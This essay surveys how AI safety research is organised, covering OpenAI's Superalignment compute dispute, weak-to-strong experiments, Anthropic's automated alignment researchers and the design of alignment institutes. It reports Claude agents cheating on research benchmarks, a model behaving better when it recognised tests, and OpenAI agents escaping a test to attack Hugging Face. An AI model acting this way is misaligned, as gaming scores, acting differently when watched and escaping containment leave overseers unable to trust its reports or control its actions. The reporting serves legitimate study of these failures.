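An AI company can ask its safety researchers to spend the next month testing a product, which may be useful but takes time from research on problems that are years away. The company can also limit what they publish. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024, he gave publishing constraints as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

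### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, as the team's leaders. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. They would check this system by using other AI systems to evaluate its work, searching its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and testing their methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

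OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording was ambiguous. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. A fifth of them for four years would provide 80 units, but a fifth of one year's work spread over four years would provide 20. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody explained which reading was right, or whether most of the computing power might come in the final year.

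The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on about six anonymous sources, who all said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share through a budget that the company reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

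A later figure is harder to interpret. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a New Yorker investigation as finding that the team received 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using at the time, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company was growing and had promised only a share of what it had in 2023. OpenAI had also expected other teams to contribute to the work, so it could have counted their compute too. Still, Kahn's sources made the right comparison, and Leike wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI probably did not keep the promise while the team existed, but only the company has the figures to confirm this.

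According to Kahn's sources, the team also lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the sources said Sutskever played no further part in directing the team. One source said the shortages had started well before the boardroom fight, in which case the fight worsened an existing problem.

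Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted rigorous testing of current models and a "very tight feedback loop". This is a reasonable view of safety research, and many people who work on alignment share it. But OpenAI had announced a different program ten months earlier, when it said that existing methods would not work on superintelligent systems.

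### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team did publish one influential experiment before it closed. People who supervise a superhuman AI will know less than the system they are supervising. Nobody can test that situation yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small AI model play the part of the person:

- They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and recorded its score. They then had it label new examples, and some of its labels were wrong.
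- They trained a much larger model on those labels and measured the result.
- They trained the larger model separately on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. This was the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the weak labels recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}.$$

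If the small model scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the larger model scores 75 percent, the larger model has recovered half of the gap. If it had reproduced the small model's answers exactly, including the mistakes, it would also have scored 60 percent and recovered none of the gap.

The larger model can beat its teacher because it learned a lot about the task in its earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to do. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. Burns and his colleagues changed the training to reinforce the larger model's confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's labels. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

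The method did much worse at training reward models, the task closest to real alignment training. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and companies use it to train chatbots. On OpenAI's private data for ChatGPT, the larger model usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, though it did better when the team trained a chain of models, each a little larger than the last.

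Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways the experiment may be too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, but a superhuman system may have knowledge that no one ever wrote down. GPT-4 was also fairly bad at copying a small model's errors, which helped it in the experiment. A superhuman system may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which is the danger in ARC's example of the stolen diamond.

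Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate, and its confidence has to roughly match how often it is right. The student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long, or it will learn the teacher's mistakes as well.

### The project continued at a competitor

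At least five of the experiment's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August 2024, based on the departures listed in Fortune (2024). Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, and his co-author Jan Hendrik Kirchner also moved there. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) cites both as authors of an April 2026 study in which AI agents did research on the weak-to-strong problem.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small public models. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, then worked for five days, sharing their results on a forum, and recovered 97 percent. The whole effort cost about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new sets of mathematics problems and 47 percent on new sets of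 coding problems.

Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the larger model choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was the most disappointing part of the study and the only part that needed an AI company, since outsiders could have rented the agents and downloaded the small models used in the rest. All of these figures are self-reported, but a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out the Sonnet 4 result.

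### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to hidden instructions. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship program and Kirchner worked at the company, so this study is self-reported too.

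Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small public model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see one another's scores and try again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

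The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic says they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours designing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

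Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, because the people had one attempt and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance when the scores are noisy. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

The scoring made a single attempt especially risky. The overall score is a geometric mean, so an idea that closes 90 percent of the gap on one test, 80 percent on another and none on a third scores zero. Revising it to close 10 percent of the gap on the third test would raise the score to about 42 percent, but only the agents could make such revisions. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

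Anthropic's summary makes automated researchers' lead over human researchers look larger than it needs to. A chart shows automated researchers closing 85 percent of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's ideas. According to the nearby text, Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

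Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these runs did no better than 30 without one. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents had all read a survey of published research and relied on it heavily. On flattery, for example, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique. Without the survey, the agents closed about 21 percent of the gap on flattery instead of 29 percent, though this test compared only one run of each kind.

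The last experiment needed Anthropic's help. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's approach was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but Sonnet 5 was working on ten failures with known tests, and Anthropic's usual training has to cover many more. The model it trained was also only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on a common index of AI capabilities to Sonnet 5's 156, so the experiment was not much like GPT-2 teaching GPT-4.

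This is part of what Superalignment set out to build, though it came from a different company, three years into Superalignment's four-year schedule. Research is harder to automate when nobody can easily score its success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two others, warns that automated researchers could produce a convincing safety argument with a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to score. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and they expect more determined cheating to be harder to catch.

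### Teams that have lasted longer

Anthropic also has an interpretability group, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Co-founder Chris Olah has led it. In 2024 the group separated the internal activity of a Claude model into millions of patterns, many of which matched recognizable ideas. When the researchers strengthened a pattern that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge constantly and even claimed to be it.

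Anthropic has since used such methods to check models before release. In September 2025 it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had internal patterns linked to recognizing tests. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests had partly depended on recognizing them. An outside group could not have found this without access to the model's weights. But the public has to rely on Anthropic to report such findings about a product it wants to sell.

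Google DeepMind has had safety researchers for much longer than Superalignment lasted. Leike was one of them before he moved to OpenAI in 2021. In August 2024, DeepMind's main team for long-term risks said it had two parts. One worked on alignment, including interpretability and ways for people to supervise stronger systems. The other tested models for dangerous abilities and helped write the company's safety rules. The team said it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 up to that point.

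This team has also publicly changed its mind. Its interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on the kind of method Anthropic had used to find the bridge pattern. In March 2025 they reported that a much simpler tool was better at detecting harmful requests, and they gave the older method lower priority. The simpler tool, called a probe, is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for one particular thing. In January 2026 DeepMind researchers wrote that their work on probes had helped the company use them in Gemini, its main AI product, to catch misuse. This is also self-reported, but it shows how quickly a company can use a result when it wants to.

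### OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety teams several more times in 2026. In February it dissolved its Mission Alignment group. According to Gizmodo, the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and then resigned in July.

In the same month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to an internal memo that WIRED saw. Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less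 than two years. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper had described much the same division of work, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether to call it a team. Whether anyone in this structure can delay a release matters more, but the statement does not cover that.

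OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what Korbak told METR. Whichever account is true, company researchers who work with outside investigators now have reason to be careful.

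In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Altman had earlier promised outsiders the same access that employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

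### Bell Labs without the telephone monopoly

Like the research department at Bell Labs, a safety team is a small group inside a large engineering company whose products keep raising new problems. But a safety team's funding is much less secure. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for research that might take decades, while OpenAI reconsidered Superalignment's computing budget every three months. OpenAI also has to compete for customers and investors. In December 2025 Altman called for improvements to ChatGPT in a "code red" memo to staff, and Dataconomy, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company wound down several projects unrelated to language models. Chen replied that OpenAI was still committed to long-term research, and that using research in real products made the science faster and more rigorous.

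Bell Labs supports part of Chen's argument, since its researchers benefited from contact with engineers. But Mervin Kelly managed research separately from development. Kelly also got the money he wanted by offering to resign, whereas Leike resigned after complaining about a shortage of chips, and OpenAI closed his team. Kelly had an easier case, because no rival telephone company would get ahead while AT&T spent money on physics.

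The purpose of the research is different too. A better amplifier improved AT&T's service, but an AI safety team may discover a reason to delay its own company's next product. Some safety work helps sell AI systems, since customers dislike invented facts and leaked personal data, two of the failures in Chen Yueh-Han's study. Executives will probably protect that work more reliably than research on superintelligent systems, which may not help any product they expect to sell this year.

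OpenAI is therefore closer to AT&T after the 1984 break-up. Google is the AI company most like AT&T before it. Most of Google's income comes from advertising, and in 2024 a US judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. DeepMind's safety team has lasted and grown, as one would expect from the comparison with Bell Labs. But Anthropic, which has no monopoly, has also kept its interpretability group since the company began in 2021. Its founders had left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, so leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the source of funding.

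## What should an alignment institute copy from the others?

Everyone at Bell Labs could tell whether an amplifier worked, and everyone at Janelia could tell whether a sensor lit up. Some alignment problems have similarly clear tests of success, but for others researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. An institute that works on both kinds should not give them the same budget, staff and deadline.

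### Matching each feature to a problem

Guaranteed long-term funding helps most with open theoretical questions, because nobody can plan the steps to an answer. One example is ARC's diamond problem, in which an AI must report a theft that its trainers can't see. A theorist who has to show results every year will sensibly pick something easier. But outsiders still cannot judge MIRI's years of secret research, so long-term donors should also ask for regular outside review. The guarantee has to cover both salaries and computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team could not rely on.

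Small groups with shared engineers suit experimental work, such as interpretability or training AI systems to debate. A group of four can think of a good experiment but would struggle to build the software and security needed to run it on a large model. Resolution has chosen a version of this design, in which research directors will control hiring and culture in their own areas, to keep the focus that small alignment teams have had, while the institute pays for security and automation across all areas. Theorists have needed fewer engineers so far, though this will change if they rely on AI systems to search for proofs.

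A committed user is most valuable for tests and monitoring tools. DeepMind adopted its probes for Gemini because it wanted to catch misuse, and governments that examine new models need reliable tests. Research on superhuman systems has no such user yet, and an AI company may push an institute toward whatever improves this year's product. As a compromise, a company could agree in advance to try a method if it passes a stated test. If the company refuses, the institute learns early that cost or inconvenience may keep the method out of use.

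A fixed term works well for a research direction that might fail, such as using singular learning theory to predict what a model will learn. After three years, outside reviewers could decide whether to continue. Limiting jobs to three years would be a mistake, because staff would start looking for their next job in the second year, probably at AI companies. Janelia's closures hurt scientists because most had to leave when their research areas ended. An alignment institute can avoid this by moving people to another direction when theirs ends.

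An FRO could take on problems that have a single buildable goal, and verified software is a good candidate. AI companies run agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep an agent's code away from other computers. A team of fifteen might write a sandbox and prove, in a language such as Lean, that no program inside it can open an outside connection. Anyone could then check the proof and try to break the software. The proof would cover only the software as the team had described it, so an administrator who left a password inside could still let an agent out.

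Evaluation tools also fit the FRO model. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers can only improve what a test can score, and that new or rare failures often have no test. They suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a test realistic enough that the model could not easily recognize it. An FRO could build that tool, but tests become too easy as models improve, so somebody has to keep replacing them after the FRO closes. A permanent organization such as METR may be better suited to maintaining the tests.

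Open theoretical questions mostly don't suit a fixed deadline. A team that promised to solve the diamond problem in five years would be tempted to replace it with a simpler problem it could solve in time. It might also commit to one approach too early, as ICOT did with logic programming.

### Conditions the older institutes did not face

Rubin and O'Shea thought twelve years was too short to judge Janelia's tools, but Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Such forecasts depend partly on whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would happen if each one-point rise on a common index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper roughly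 estimates the gain per point at 9 percent since the launch of coding agents and suggests it has been rising, but stresses that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

An institute therefore can't know whether it has three years or fifteen. It is better to fund both quick projects and slow theory, with a separate budget for the theory so that urgent projects can't use up its money. An institute that funds only work that will produce results within three years will mostly duplicate what AI companies already do, while theory alone may arrive too late.

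Access to the best models is another new condition. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their most advanced models from general release for long periods. The companies may refuse to share these models with an institute that has weak security, or may need someone else's permission to share them. Suppose adequate security costs $1 million a year. A team of 20 with an annual budget of $6 million can afford it, but two researchers with $600,000 cannot. The ice-rink argument for sharing a facility applies here too, and a researcher without the facility may be unable to do the experiment at all.

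Salaries make hiring harder too. Mervin Kelly recruited physicists during the Depression, when few companies wanted them, whereas alignment institutes compete with some of the richest companies in the world for the same people. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats competitive pay and enough computing power as conditions for starting an institute. But a small field has limited money, and a grant hires half as many researchers if each costs $600,000 a year instead of $300,000.

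Measuring success is a deeper problem. Researchers can improve a model's coding by training it, testing it and trying again, but they cannot safely release a superhuman model to find out whether it will cause serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment researchers must therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. Experts may disagree about that judgement, and even when they agree, they may be wrong.

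More evidence helps less if it all has the same fault. Suppose three tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous models. All three will miss one dangerous model in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same models.

Alignment results can also speed up AI development. Geoffrey Irving did important early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution calls this today's primary alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Bell's patents did more good once any company could use them, but an alignment institute has to consider who else will use a result before publishing it. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, after checking each result for possible harmful uses. That policy seems better than MIRI's general secrecy, which kept results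 from useful critics as well as dangerous readers.

The same risk applies to the people an institute trains. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay, had spent two years helping MIRI recruit through workshops. The participant whom the commenter had most clearly persuaded to take AI seriously then quit an unrelated job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But an alignment institute that counts former staff among its achievements should check what they are working on now.

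### One team of twenty or ten pairs?

Suppose a donor has $30 million and a researcher costs $300,000 a year. The money pays for 100 person-years of work, or 20 researchers for five years. The donor can put them in one team or split them among several.

Assume that every team large enough for the problem has a 0.1 chance of solving it, and that teams succeed or fail independently. With $n$ such teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

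$$1-(1-0.1)^n.$$

The best arrangement then depends on how many people the problem needs:

| Arrangement | Two needed | Five needed | Fifteen needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four teams of five | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Ten pairs | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

If two people are enough, the pairs are more than six times as likely to succeed as the single team. If the problem needs 15, only the single team has any chance. The last column assumes the three cases are equally likely, and teams of five do slightly best there. A donor who cannot tell whether a problem needs two people or five should avoid the pairs, because they have no chance if it needs five.

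The assumptions are unfair to the large team. Twenty people may well solve a problem more often than five, since they can include more specialists and check one another's work. The large team would need a 0.34 chance of success to match four teams of five, and 0.65 to match ten pairs when two people are enough. It can also run four projects at once, which gives it the same 0.34 chance under these assumptions, and its director can move people to whichever project is going well. But a director with a bad idea can spoil all four projects.

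Separate teams are rarely independent, either. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Teams may also share a mistake. Suppose every team makes the same assumption, and it has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every team fails; if it is right, each team has a 0.2 chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one of the ten pairs succeeds falls from 0.65 to 0.45, and for the four teams of five it falls from 0.34 to 0.30. If success depended only on that assumption, ten teams would have no better chance than one.

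Alignment teams could plausibly share the same mistakes. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that non-profits in the field have no market to correct them, and learn mainly from funders, AI companies and what people in the San Francisco area admire. Ten teams that all want to please the same funder may make the same bet. A donor can reduce this risk by choosing teams that disagree about the problem.

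The example also assumes that someone will recognize the right answer. Suppose each team has a 0.09 chance of producing a convincing solution that is wrong. With ten independent teams, the chance of at least one such solution is 0.61. False proofs of a mathematical theorem do little harm, because a computer can reject them. But a company that believed a false solution for controlling a superhuman system could release something dangerous. A donor who funds ten pairs should therefore keep some money for people whose only job is to find mistakes in the pairs' work.

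### The argument over large central institutes

The Centre for Future Generations wants a European institute with €30–35 billion for its first three years, roughly 200 times Resolution's grant. Part of the institute would work like Janelia, with permanent teams in one place, and the rest would work like DARPA, whose program directors pay researchers elsewhere. The permanent teams would handle sensitive work and projects where people need to combine ideas quickly. The outside teams are meant to keep the institute flexible.

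In a separate submission on the European plans, the Centre for Future Generations argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by combining huge computing resources with dense groups of excellent researchers. This is weak evidence for an alignment institute, because the Centre chose three famous successes, and they succeeded mostly at making AI more capable. The proposed institute would also develop new hardware and improve Europe's competitiveness, so alignment researchers might have to compete for chips with colleagues building products, as they do inside companies.

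European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a government centre intended to make sense whether dangerous systems arrive soon or much later.

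*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay from mid-2026, opposes the idea for different reasons. It argues that the politically realistic version is a European company-like laboratory that would remain two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. It argues that a centre for safety research would not help much either, because the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will. It favours an international treaty banning the most dangerous uses and developments, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

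The criticism of a laboratory that is always catching up is persuasive. The case against a research centre is weaker, because inspectors would need tests that show whether a system has crossed a forbidden line, and somebody has to invent those tests. The author accepts that readers who reject the premise about enforcement may reach a different conclusion. Anyone who thinks current methods will fail on superhuman systems has reason to reject that premise, since a government cannot enforce the use of a method that does not exist.

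*Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* warns that a government or a few AI companies could settle on a narrow goal too early. It instead recommends small collaborations that gradually join together, with shared equipment and a broad purpose. Its model is CERN, where scientists from many fields use machines that no single group could afford. This approach would keep research varied but could be slow, and the author doubts that universities will organize themselves this way soon. The essay also concedes that a central institute can work with the right goal, citing the UK AI Security Institute.

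*AI safety undervalues founders* argues for many new organizations. Its author, who founded one, thinks the field has plenty of promising research directions for new people to join. If good ideas are scarce, the author would fund many long shots in the hope that a few succeed. Experienced commenters replied that founding a research group is very hard because founders must make difficult judgements with few mentors and little feedback. One added that founders should look for problems everyone else has neglected rather than start the fifth company that tests AI models. That advice fits the calculation about the pairs, where having more of them helps only if they try different things.

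Teams can share chips and security without sharing a research direction, so an institute could rent secure access to outside teams and let them choose their own questions. Resolution is moving partly in this direction. It hopes to share its automation tools with other groups but is unsure whether security rules will allow it. Donors could make outside access a condition of their support. The UK's Alignment Project is the most dispersed alternative, with its first 60 projects in eight countries, according to GovConExec. But a grant alone does not give a small team access to a company's best model.

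### Will agents replace people or use up the chips?

AI agents could reduce the number of people a project needs. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 a year full-time. Running one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour, so one researcher's annual pay would cover eight agents running day and night. If agents write the code and run the experiments, a project that once needed five people may need only two. In the earlier example, reducing the number needed from five to two raises the pairs' chance of success from 0 to 0.65.

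A small team may also get some of the benefits of a large institute from its agents. Chen and colleagues found that five agents closed 23 percent of the gap on flattery when they could read one another's results, and 17 percent when they could not. This resembles a spillover between colleagues, though each figure comes from a single run.

But agents may make separate teams more alike, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to choose the same approach. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on power seeking, 95 percent of their methods used one general technique. Ten pairs that all rent the same model could have less variety in their approaches than ten pairs working without agents, so a donor might ask them to use models from different companies.

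People would still have to choose the questions, build the tests and check arguments that no test can score. If those jobs need five experts with different backgrounds, faster coding will not reduce the team to two. Cunningham and colleagues list this need for people as one possible limit on AI research, because agents may do most of a project but lack the judgement to choose what is worth trying.

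Computing power may become the tighter limit. Each half-hour attempt by Chen and colleagues' agents used one chip and would cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. At that price, training on 1,000 chips for a week would cost about $500,000, so the donor's $30 million would pay for only about 60 attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious failures may appear only when a model works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them.

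Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. An elasticity above 1 means people and chips can largely replace each other, while one near 0 means extra people add little without extra chips.

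The answer depended on how they counted computing power. When they counted all of it, the elasticity was 2.58, because chips had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies had bought many more of them per employee. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, the elasticity was –0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from 0. Each such experiment had become more expensive because the largest models had grown so quickly.

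We can't tell from the data which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

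How much AI agents would help an alignment institute probably varies by subject. A theorist working on logical induction or debate can test many ideas with a proof checker or a small model, so cheap agents should help a great deal. Someone who studies behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems needs those systems and enough chips to run them. The example spent the donor's whole $30 million on people. If a third of it went on chips, the rest would pay for 13 people for five years. A problem that needs 15 people would then be out of reach unless agents could do the work of the other two.
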